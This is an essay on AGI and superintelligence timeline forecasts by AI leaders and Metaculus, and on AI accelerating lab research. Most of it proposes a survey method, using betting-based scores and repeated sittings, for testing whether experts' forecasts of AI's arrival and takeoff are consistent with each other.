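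According to *AGI Forecasting*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeated in January 2026 that AI at the level of a Nobel laureate would arrive by 2026 or 2027. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted that such AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He expects only a tenfold acceleration, even with millions of such AIs, because experiments and clinical trials take time however intelligent the researchers are. This explanation makes his early date consistent with the limited acceleration he predicts.

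Google DeepMind co-founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg give different forecasts for AGI, but they also define it differently and could expect the same events. In October 2026, the Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* that Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years. In November, Legg gave a 65% chance of minimal AGI before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Legg's minimal AGI can do the kinds of thinking that people typically can. Hassabis requires the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has proposed testing whether an AI that knew only what people knew in 1911 could come up with general relativity. The lag between AGI and superintelligence would be longer if measured from Legg's milestone.

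Neither Hassabis's nor Legg's public forecasts give that lag. Hassabis told the *Guardian* in August 2025 that AI's impact could be ten times as big as the Industrial Revolution's and perhaps ten times as fast. If the Industrial Revolution took about a century, that suggests about a decade of upheaval, but this describes AI's effect on the world rather than its abilities. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein et al., with Legg as senior author) defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of experts in almost every field, but gives no date for it. Legg's statements here aren't inconsistent, since none of them forecasts the lag.

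Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AI agents would take about a decade to work properly. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that month, he also said AGI would leave economic growth at its historical rate of roughly 2%. He sees AI as a continuation of the automation that computers have brought for decades, and he expects society to adopt it gradually. This is a coherent reason to expect little change in growth, although a critic could ask why AI that can do any job would spread at the same pace as earlier software.

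Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, doubts that current systems are as intelligent as a cat. *AGI Timelines* describes his objection as structural, since he thinks the whole approach needs replacing. LeCun said in 2024 that human-level AI would come gradually and would not be an event. A single missing insight would suggest a sudden takeoff, so he must think that several are missing, or that a new approach would take years to develop after its discovery.

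Definitions also affect how people judge a speaker's forecasting record. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* calls chief executives' forecasts weak evidence, citing a 2023 podcast in which Amodei seemed to predict AGI within two to three years. But Amodei had described an AI that could pass for a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. That is a far less demanding standard than matching a Nobel laureate, and AI arguably met it on time.

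Todd scored forecasts for the 18 months to October 2026 and found that company leaders had been only a little too optimistic, even though they have an interest in making AI sound close. Almost everyone else had expected too little progress. Developments the leaders predicted in six months generally took six to eighteen. This supports their short-term forecasts of AI's abilities, but it is not evidence about their forecasts of takeoff. An early date attracts investors, while a violent takeoff could alarm regulators, so a chief executive might be tempted to describe AI that comes early and changes the world gently.

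### Did AI speed up Google DeepMind's research?

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of AI capability had kept rising at a steady rate. A month later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

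The two statements conflict less than they seem to. By recursive self-improvement, Kavukcuoglu meant that AI helps people design, train and debug its successors. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that he didn't claim this process runs on its own. AI's help can be important even if progress doesn't speed up. Suppose each year's improvement takes 25% more research than the previous year's, and AI supplies the extra 25%. The capability index would then keep rising at the same rate, but it would rise more slowly without AI, so Kavukcuoglu could truthfully call AI a major factor.

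He also credited self-improvement for the pace of releases. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, each with its own balance of speed and depth. But a company can release more versions of a model without improving its best one any faster.

One difference remains, in how the company and Kavukcuoglu explained Gemini's gains. In October, the company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organizational investment. Kavukcuoglu attributed the gains of Argon's series to self-improvement. Both could have contributed, but the emphasis changed within weeks. Competition might explain the change. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reports that Google had begun to cite its fast releases as a sign that it was at the forefront of self-improvement. At the time, its best model ranked tenth on a leading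 index and its flagship was months late. A change of leadership can't explain the change in emphasis, because Kavukcuoglu took charge in August, according to 羅 (2026), in *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良*.

Combining all these statements into a single belief held by DeepMind would be a mistake. Joining Legg's date to Kavukcuoglu's remark, for example, could produce a forecast of early arrival followed by an explosion, which neither man has made. Outsiders also disagree about what DeepMind's founder, Hassabis, thinks. One writer claims that he doesn't believe in recursive self-improvement and is steering Google accordingly. Turing Post disputes this and replies that Google's chief executive and founders steer the company.

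Anthropic's experience looks different from that of DeepMind, which reports no acceleration. METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer per day, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Someone who treats AI-written code as the start of a takeoff would therefore see one at both companies, despite this difference.

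### Metaculus's dates and its lag

The forecasting site Metaculus has separate questions on when "weakly general" AI will arrive, when "general" AI will arrive, and how long it will take to get from weakly general AI to superintelligence. Weakly general AI has to pass a conversation test, solve language puzzles, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old Atari game. General AI has to get through two hours of hostile questioning, assemble a model car, answer expert questions and solve interview-level programming problems. Metaculus has defined superintelligence as AI that can do any task a person could do in 2021 at least as well as the best humans, so superintelligence should come no earlier than general AI.

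In the second half of 2026, the median forecast dates were 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI and 8 November 2030 for general AI. The median forecast for the lag between weakly general AI and superintelligence was 28.1 months. Adding this lag to the first date puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before general AI.

Forecasters noticed this problem years ago. In *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice*, one called it an inconsistency that people had already pointed out at least twice. The post *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* later repeated the comparison with newer figures:

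| | From weakly general to general AI (difference between medians) | From weak AGI to superintelligence (median answer) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier exchange | 11 years | About 10 months |
| Later post | 57 months | 26 months |
| Second half of 2026 | 38 months | 28 months |

The mismatch is now much smaller. A commenter on the later post pointed out that it may not be a contradiction, because the difference between two medians need not equal the median difference. Metaculus also publishes the 25th and 75th percentiles for the dates and lags, which allow a better test. The next table combines the forecasts for the weak AGI date and the lag, assuming that the two are independent and interpolating linearly between the published percentiles. The range in the last row covers every possible distribution of weak AGI dates after the 75th percentile.

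| By | General AI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March 2028 | 25% | 17% |
| 8 November 2030 | 50% | 39% |
| October 2036 | 75% | 55–71% |

The Metaculus forecasts are consistent in that they never give superintelligence a higher probability than general AI by the same date. But they would be inconsistent if an earlier arrival of general AI always meant a shorter lag before superintelligence. The median arrival date and the median lag would then add exactly, giving superintelligence a 50% chance by January 2030. A forecaster who accepted all three Metaculus medians would therefore have to believe that the link between arrival and lag is weaker than this or absent. The AI Futures Model also links early arrival to fast takeoff, but much less tightly.

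Even without a link, the forecasts imply a very fast takeoff from general AI. They give a 50% chance of general AI by November 2030, and superintelligence would already exist in 39 of those 50 percentage points. Some forecasters may expect robots that can assemble a model car to arrive late, when AI is already superhuman at nearly everything else. Someone also has to test general AI and announce the result, which could happen well after it exists.

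The two questions also had different respondents. About 1,900 forecasters have answered the question about general AI, but only 357 have answered the one about the lag, *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021). Some may not have updated their answers in years. The median answer to the lag question was 42.2 months in November 2024 and 32.6 months in October 2025. Over the two years in which it fell to 28.1 months, the median date for weakly general AI barely changed overall, although it was June 2028 in June 2026.

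A takeoff can appear to shorten like this without anyone changing their mind about AI's future. The test for weakly general AI has odd conditions, such as training on fewer than ten copies of the school exam. If such conditions delay the official date while AI keeps improving, less improvement will remain between that date and superintelligence.

Metaculus forecasters also expect the world economy to grow by 7.4% a year five years after AGI. Only 35 people have answered, and AGI may mean something different in the other questions. But anyone who accepts both this figure and the median lag expects growth under superintelligence to be only about two and a half times the recent rate of 3%. That would require slow adoption or some other bottleneck.

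### Forecasting benchmarks doesn't settle the date

Epoch AI analysed an AI Digest survey in which 421 people forecast AI's results at the end of 2025 on five benchmarks, covering machine learning research, programming, cybersecurity, computer use and mathematics. People who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 tended to forecast higher scores than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Their average accuracy scores were −0.014 and +0.059, on a scale where individuals ranged from about −6 to 2, and chance could easily explain the difference.

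The comparison leaves out most sceptics. Ninety percent of respondents expected HLMI by 2040, so most of the "late" group expected it in the 2030s. The result is weak evidence about academics who expect it in 2080.

A forecaster can be right about benchmarks and still learn little about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. They disagree about how much benchmark scores reveal about progress toward AGI. Erdil could forecast record scores every year and never move his AGI date earlier, and his forecasts would still be consistent with each other.

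The same respondents were much less accurate about revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Since they had forecast most of the benchmarks well, their main mistake was misjudging how quickly better AI would lead to sales. Someone who had expected AI to arrive early but spread slowly should have revised her forecast of its spread more than her forecast of its arrival.

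## How to test whether an expert's beliefs are consistent

Researchers could test whether an expert's beliefs about arrival and takeoff are consistent by having the expert answer six questions. Neither Müller and Bostrom's survey nor Metaculus has the same person answer all six. A full test would take each expert perhaps an hour, spread over three sittings.

### Two milestones and six questions

The test needs two milestones with one definition each, and the second must be impossible without the first. These would work:

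- Human-level AI can do every task that people do on a computer as well as a typical professional, at no greater cost.
- Superintelligence can do every one of those tasks better than the best human, also at no greater cost.

Both definitions leave out physical work, so experts don't have to predict when robots will be able to do it. Both concern what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. The assumption about wars, bans and other disruptions should also be the same in every question, which it wasn't in the 2023 survey.

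Before asking for any numbers, researchers ask respondents whether superintelligence could exist before human-level AI. Anyone who says yes is defining these milestones differently from the researchers, who should resolve the difference before continuing.

Suppose the engineer takes the test. For simplicity, assume she is certain that human-level AI will arrive eventually.

| Question | Her answer |
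|---|---|
| How likely is human-level AI by the end of 2035? | 50% |
| How likely is human-level AI by the end of 2040? | 65% |
| Once human-level AI arrives, how likely is superintelligence within five years? | 70% |
| How likely is that if human-level AI arrives by the end of 2035? | 80% |
| How likely is that if human-level AI arrives later? | 60% |
| How likely is superintelligence by the end of 2040? | 25% |

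Most of her answers are consistent with each other. Her probability of human-level AI rises with time, and she thinks superintelligence by 2040 is less likely than human-level AI by 2040. She thinks early and late arrival are equally likely, so her overall answer about the lag should be 70%, halfway between 80% and 60%, and it is.

Her last answer is inconsistent with her others. If human-level AI arrives by the end of 2035 and superintelligence follows within five years, superintelligence will exist by the end of 2040. Her other answers imply a 40% chance of this sequence (50% × 80%), yet she puts the total chance of superintelligence by the end of 2040 at only 25%.

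### Order, format and repetition

Researchers could randomly split 200 experts into four groups of 50. Two groups would answer the date questions first, and the other two the lag questions first. Within each pair, one group would give probabilities for fixed years, and the other years for fixed probabilities. If the groups that start with the lag questions give later dates for human-level AI, the order of the questions is affecting the answers.

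Each person should answer in only one format per sitting. Grace and colleagues did this to avoid confusing people, and here it also prevents a difference between formats from looking like a conflict in someone's beliefs. When people answer in years, researchers must also fit a curve through each person's points to find the chance by 2040. Adamczewski has published code for analysing such answers. A conflict shouldn't count if it disappears under a different reasonable curve.

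At the first sitting, the six questions should have unrelated questions between them, so that people don't adjust one answer to match another. Two to four weeks later, everyone answers some of the questions again. The differences between their first and second answers show how much answers vary when nothing relevant has happened.

### From answers to a score

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures inconsistency as the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee per dollar of tickets by trading at the stated probabilities. Unlike a pass-or-fail test, this measure distinguishes a gap of one percentage point from a gap of forty.

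The man who gave superintelligence a 60% chance and human-level AI a 50% chance by 2040 was sure to lose at least 10 cents on two $1 tickets, or 5 cents per dollar. To make his answers coherent while keeping the largest change as small as possible, he would move each by five points, to 55%. For ordinary probabilities, the guaranteed loss per dollar always equals this smallest possible change. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) credits De Bona and Finger with showing in 2015 that betting scores and distance scores coincide.

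Three of the engineer's answers conflict, so a bettor needs three tickets:

- He buys a ticket from her for 25 cents that pays $1 if superintelligence exists by the end of 2040.
- He sells her a ticket for 80 cents that pays $1 if superintelligence follows an early arrival within five years. If human-level AI doesn't arrive by the end of 2035, she gets her 80 cents back.
- He sells her a ticket for 40 cents that pays 80 cents if human-level AI arrives by the end of 2035.

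He starts with 95 cents of her money (80 + 40 − 25).

| What happens | He collects | He pays or refunds | His profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI by 2035, superintelligence within five years | $1.00 | $1.80 | $0.15 |
| Human-level AI by 2035, no superintelligence by 2040 | $0 | $0.80 | $0.15 |
| No human-level AI by 2035, no superintelligence by 2040 | $0 | $0.80 | $0.15 |

If superintelligence arrives by 2040 in some other way, he makes $1.15. His guaranteed 15 cents equals the gap between the 40% her answers imply and the 25% she stated. The tickets could pay a total of $2.80, so her score is 5.4 cents per dollar.

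The match with distance still holds if a change to a conditional answer counts in proportion to the probability of its condition. Her nearest coherent answers are then about 45% for an early arrival, 68% for a short lag after it, and 30% for superintelligence by 2040. The first and last answers each change by 5.4 points. The lag answer changes by 12 points, which also counts as 5.4 because the probability of an early arrival is now 45%.

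Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use a different betting score, in which an error counts for more when an answer is close to 0% or 100%. For her three answers, the formula is:

score = −2 ln[ √(p × q × r) + √((1 − p × q) × (1 − r)) ]

Here p is the chance of an early arrival, q is the chance of a short lag after it, and r is the chance of superintelligence by 2040. Her answers of 50%, 80% and 25% give a score of 0.026. Paleka and colleagues count a score of 0.01 or more as a failure. Someone who gives 50% to one outcome and 60% to its opposite would score about 0.01. Their method would change her answers to 43%, 74% and 32%.

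Both scores depend on which questions people answer. Andrews and Sarkar point out that adding questions can raise their score but never lower it, because each new answer may conflict with the rest. Scores are therefore comparable only between people who answered the same questions.

### What tests of language models have found

Most recent work on such scores concerns language models, which people increasingly use for forecasting. Models suit this kind of test better than people do, because people remember at least some of their earlier answers. Researchers can ask a model each question in a separate session, where it has no access to what it answered before.

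Paleka and colleagues tested models from 2024 on ten rules of probability, using questions from forecasting sites and questions based on news articles. The table shows four of the rules. The last column gives the correlation, across models, between inconsistency and forecasting error, first for the forecasting-site questions and then for the news questions.

| Rule | How often OpenAI's o1-mini failed | Correlation with error |
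|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 58%, 52% | 0.60, −0.36 |
| An event is no likelier than one it requires | 27%, 18% | 0.51, 0.21 |
| The chance of A, times the chance of B given A, equals the chance of both | 41%, 66% | 0.92, 0.71 |
| An overall chance is the weighted average of the conditional ones | 47%, 45% | 0.20, −0.11 |

Of the four rules, the one about conditional probabilities predicted accuracy best, and it is closely related to the one the engineer broke. But Paleka and colleagues tested few models, and part of the correlation exists because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. We don't know whether the same rule would pick out the better forecasters among AI experts.

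They also warn that a lazy forecaster could pass several checks by answering 50% every time. This forecaster would also pass the engineer's lag check, since 50% × 50% is only 25%. To catch this, researchers could add a seventh question, "If human-level AI exists by the end of 2040, how likely is it that superintelligence does too?" An expert's answer, multiplied by her probability of human-level AI by 2040, must equal her probability of superintelligence by 2040. Someone who answers 50% throughout fails because the product is 25%, not 50%.

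Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 newer models about the next day's movements in share prices. A bettor could have guaranteed a profit of 0.2 cents per dollar against the most coherent model and 20 cents against the least. The more coherent models were generally more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The researchers then varied the questions for the most coherent model, and three of their results are relevant to testing people.

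When the model answered all fourteen questions about a share in one session, its incoherence almost disappeared. It could make its answers consistent but didn't when it saw one question at a time. An expert might do the same, so researchers should ask the questions separately in the first session and together in a later one. If her answers conflict only when the questions are asked separately, she can reconcile her beliefs but hadn't done so before.

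The model gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions, so random variation wasn't the main cause of its incoherence. People's answers are likely to vary much more, which is why people need to take the test twice.

Irrelevant remarks, such as a mention that the person asking had 70% phone battery, made the model much less coherent. Experiments have found that people's estimates also shift with details that shouldn't matter, so the form shouldn't show other forecasters' dates, or any other stray numbers, near the questions.

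*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) adds a preliminary check of whether a model gives the same probability to two descriptions of the same event. The 2023 survey's answers about tasks and occupations suggest that experts need this check too. A few respondents could get a reworded definition of human-level AI at the second sitting. If the rewording moves their dates by decades, a conflict between their dates and their lags means little.

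### Conditional trees

A score can show that an expert's answers conflict, but not the reasoning behind them. The Forecasting Research Institute has developed an interview that could reveal that reasoning. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes one-hour interviews with three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and catastrophic risk. Each person estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, named events that would change the estimate a lot, and gave a new estimate for each. The result is a tree with a branch for each way the events could turn out. People learned the method in about ten minutes.

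The researchers turned the events into 75 forecasting questions and ranked them by the estimated share of a person's uncertainty about extinction that each answer would remove on average. Eight superforecasters rated the questions due to be settled by 2030. Those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular questions from forecasting sites. The best question, about whether people would respond effectively after AI had caused many deaths, would remove 6.3% of the superforecasters' uncertainty, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question.

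The same interview could ask about both arrival and takeoff. For example, the engineer might say that the most informative event would be AI running entire research projects on its own by 2030, and give it a 40% chance.

| | If it happens (40%) | If it doesn't (60%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI by the end of 2035 | 80% | 30% | 50% |
| Superintelligence within five years of human-level AI | 85% | 60% | 70% |

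By the institute's measure, this event would remove about 6% of her uncertainty about the lag. It also makes both an early arrival and a short lag more likely, which gives her a reason to link the two. If nothing else links them, the tree implies a 76% chance of a short lag after an early arrival and 64% after a late one. She had said 80% and 60%, so the event explains 12 of the 20 percentage points between her answers. An interviewer could ask her what explains the other 8.

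The institute's survey also checked answers for coherence as people entered them. If someone's overall chance of extinction was lower than the chance of a particular event multiplied by the chance of extinction given that event, the form prompted them to revise their answers. McCaslin and colleagues then followed up on any answers that still broke the rule. The engineer's answers break the same rule, so a similar form would have caught her mistake immediately. Prompting revisions is sensible for getting usable forecasts, but anyone measuring consistency needs to save the first answers, since the revised ones will nearly always pass.

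Conditional trees take a lot of experts' time and effort. The experts were willing to be interviewed but were much less keen to rate questions afterwards, and the eleven who did rated only three or six each. Interviewing all 200 respondents for an hour each would be excessive, so researchers could interview only those whose answers conflict, plus a few whose answers don't, for comparison.

### Letting people repair their own answers

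Arithmetic can make the engineer's answers coherent, but it doesn't show which of them was wrong, so it may worsen a good answer. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of repairing forecasts by GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, on almost 1,600 questions. Moving the answers to the nearest coherent set reduced the average squared error by 2.8%. The researchers then trained a small model to revise the answers after reading GPT-5.1's reasons for them, which reduced the error by 9.3%. Without the reasons, the same method reduced it by only 2.7%. The small model had learned from past questions with known outcomes, and nobody has such a record for takeoffs. Still, the result is a good reason to ask people why they gave an answer before changing it.

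At the second sitting, after the repeated questions, the interviewer therefore shows the engineer her three conflicting answers and explains the rule they break. The order of the answers on the page should be random, so that people don't always change the first one. The interviewer shouldn't suggest new numbers. The engineer can change any answer, keep all three and explain why they don't conflict, or say that she misread a question. Her reason could lead to very different repairs:

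| | First answer | Nearest coherent set | "I was picturing a 2040 in which AI came late" | "I forgot that governments might step in" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI by 2035 | 50% | 45% | 50% | 50% |
| Short lag after early arrival | 80% | 68% | 80% | 50% |
| Superintelligence by 2040 | 25% | 30% | 40% | 25% |

In the third column, she really believed her stated lag, so she now expects superintelligence sooner than she had said. In the fourth, her forecast for 2040 already allowed for regulation but her lag did not, so she now expects a slower takeoff. Her other lag answers would have to change too. The nearest coherent set of answers is a compromise that fits neither explanation. In a group of 200 people, if most raised their chance of superintelligence by 2040, they had probably never worked out what their lag implied. If most lengthened the lag instead, much of the talk about fast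 takeoffs may be less precise than it sounds.

This process risks creating consistency that wasn't in the expert's beliefs. Few people like to leave a contradiction standing once an interviewer has pointed it out, and the easiest way to remove it is to change whichever number they care about least. The engineer would then leave with consistent answers that she had never believed and might forget within a week. Paleka and colleagues found that adjusting a model's answers to satisfy one rule didn't reliably make them more consistent with other rules or make its forecasts more accurate.

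Only the first answers should count as evidence of how consistent people were before the test. A random half of the respondents should review their answers without hearing about any conflict, since some people will correct themselves whenever they get a second chance. At a third sitting, a month later, everyone should answer new questions, such as the chance of human-level AI by 2032, of a lag under three years after that, and of superintelligence by 2035. The engineer's new answers should fit together and match her explanation if she has really changed her mind, but they will probably conflict again if she only adjusted three numbers to make them agree.

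Even if it doesn't return, the critic is partly right, because the test may have led her to form a belief she didn't have before. Her first answers would then be poor evidence of what she thought about takeoff, and anyone quoting them as her opinion should stop.

### Judging a failure

Four kinds of explanation could account for a conflict like the engineer's, and researchers should rule out the more innocent ones first.

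| Explanation | How to check | What to conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Compare the gap with how much answers vary between sittings | Nothing about this person |
| Different definitions | Ask what each milestone includes, then repeat the questions with that definition | The beliefs may be consistent, but the answers describe different events |
| An unstated assumption | Ask what would have to be true for all the answers to be right | The beliefs are consistent if she accepts the assumption in every answer |
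| Contradiction | She accepts the definitions and the rule, and has no further assumption to offer | At least one belief has to change |

Suppose the repeated questions show that answers vary with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The gap between the 40% her answers imply and the 25% she gave would then have a standard deviation of about 7 points. Her 15-point gap is 2.2 times that, which would rarely happen by chance. If answers varied by ten points, her gap would be only 1.1 standard deviations, too small to be good evidence that her beliefs are inconsistent. Averaging her answers from two sittings would reduce this random variation by about 30%.

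One sensible rule is to investigate only gaps of at least twice the usual variation. Even if all 200 respondents were consistent, random error would make at most about five fail this check. Noise that pulls answers toward 50% can't explain the engineer's inconsistency. It would have raised her 25% and lowered her 80%, so her underlying beliefs would conflict even more than her answers do.

Paleka and colleagues offer an alternative method for when people answer only once. They treat a forecaster as someone who imagines some number of possible futures and counts how often an event happens in them. If the engineer had imagined 25 futures for each question, her gap would be 1.2 standard deviations, which is unremarkable. With 100 futures, it would be 2.4. The method's weakness is that the researcher has to choose the number of futures.

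Even after the opening question, the engineer may be using two definitions. She may agree that superintelligence requires human-level AI but picture a laboratory prototype when she thinks about the lag and a product on sale when she thinks about 2040. The researchers can check by asking her, "What would you expect to see in the year it arrives?" If her answers no longer conflict under a single definition, the researchers should report them under that definition and count her as consistent.

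Unstated assumptions are harder to judge, because a clever person can invent one to make almost any set of answers seem consistent. The assumption should therefore apply to all the questions, and the expert should accept its consequences. If the engineer says governments will delay superintelligence, she should also lower her estimate of the chance that it arrives by 2040 if human-level AI comes early and alarms governments. If she won't, she is probably using the assumption only to defend her answers.

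The remaining cases are contradictions, like that of the engineer who had been picturing a late arrival. Her expertise may still be valuable, and her early date may still be right. But until she decides which answer to change, nobody should combine her date and her lag to forecast superintelligence.

### A first attempt with existing data

Before paying for a new survey, researchers could learn something from the answers that AI Impacts published from its 2023 survey. About 62% of participants dated HLMI, so roughly 175 to 185 of the people who received each takeoff question should have done so too. Researchers could pair the two answers and see whether people who expect HLMI early also give a higher chance of fast change afterwards. Different explanations predict different results:

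| What might drive the answers | What people who expect HLMI early should say about fast change |
|---|---|
| Belief that AI research pays off well | More likely |
| Belief that unused chips will pile up | Less likely |
| A milder idea of what HLMI means | Less likely |
| No thought about how the two are linked | Equally likely |
| A habit of giving high probabilities | More likely, but only in the fixed-years format |

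As the last row shows, the question format can make answers look linked. In the fixed-years format, someone who tends to give high numbers will give a high chance to both HLMI within 20 years and fast change. In the other format, people answer the date question with a number of years, so this habit doesn't create the same link. A link that appears in both formats is therefore more convincing. Researchers could combine the formats by ranking people from early to late within each one, which avoids fitting curves.

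The sample is big enough to find a moderate link but not a weak one. The table gives the smallest correlation that researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting at the usual 5% threshold:

| Who is included | People | Smallest detectable correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One takeoff question, if everyone had dated HLMI | 300 | 0.16 |
| One takeoff question, only those who dated HLMI | About 180 | 0.21 |
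| The same, in one format | About 90 | 0.29 |
| All three takeoff questions combined | About 540 | 0.12 |

If people's answers about fast change have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, a correlation of 0.21 means that the half who expect advanced AI earlier and the half who expect it later differ by about ten points on average. Researchers could easily miss a difference of five points, so failing to find a difference wouldn't show that experts see no link. Researchers should also choose one main comparison in advance, because three questions, two formats and two time limits for most answers allow about a dozen. If those comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be nearly one in two.

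Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that anyone is inconsistent, or that any individual thinks an early arrival makes a short lag more likely.

The same data allow one direct test of individuals' beliefs, but only about arrival dates. Most participants also estimated when AI would be able to do four of the survey's 39 tasks, using the same format throughout. HLMI requires machines to do every task, so nobody should give it a higher chance of arriving within 20 years than AI that can fold laundry or wire a house. The group's forecasts break this rule in one case, because Grace and colleagues report a 50% chance of HLMI within 24 years but of AI solving long-standing mathematical problems only within 27. That task is debatable, since machines could outperform every human worker without solving problems that no human has solved. For ordinary tasks, researchers could count how many people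 gave HLMI the higher chance. If many did, conflicts between dates and lags would be less surprising, because comparing two dates is easier than combining a date with a lag.
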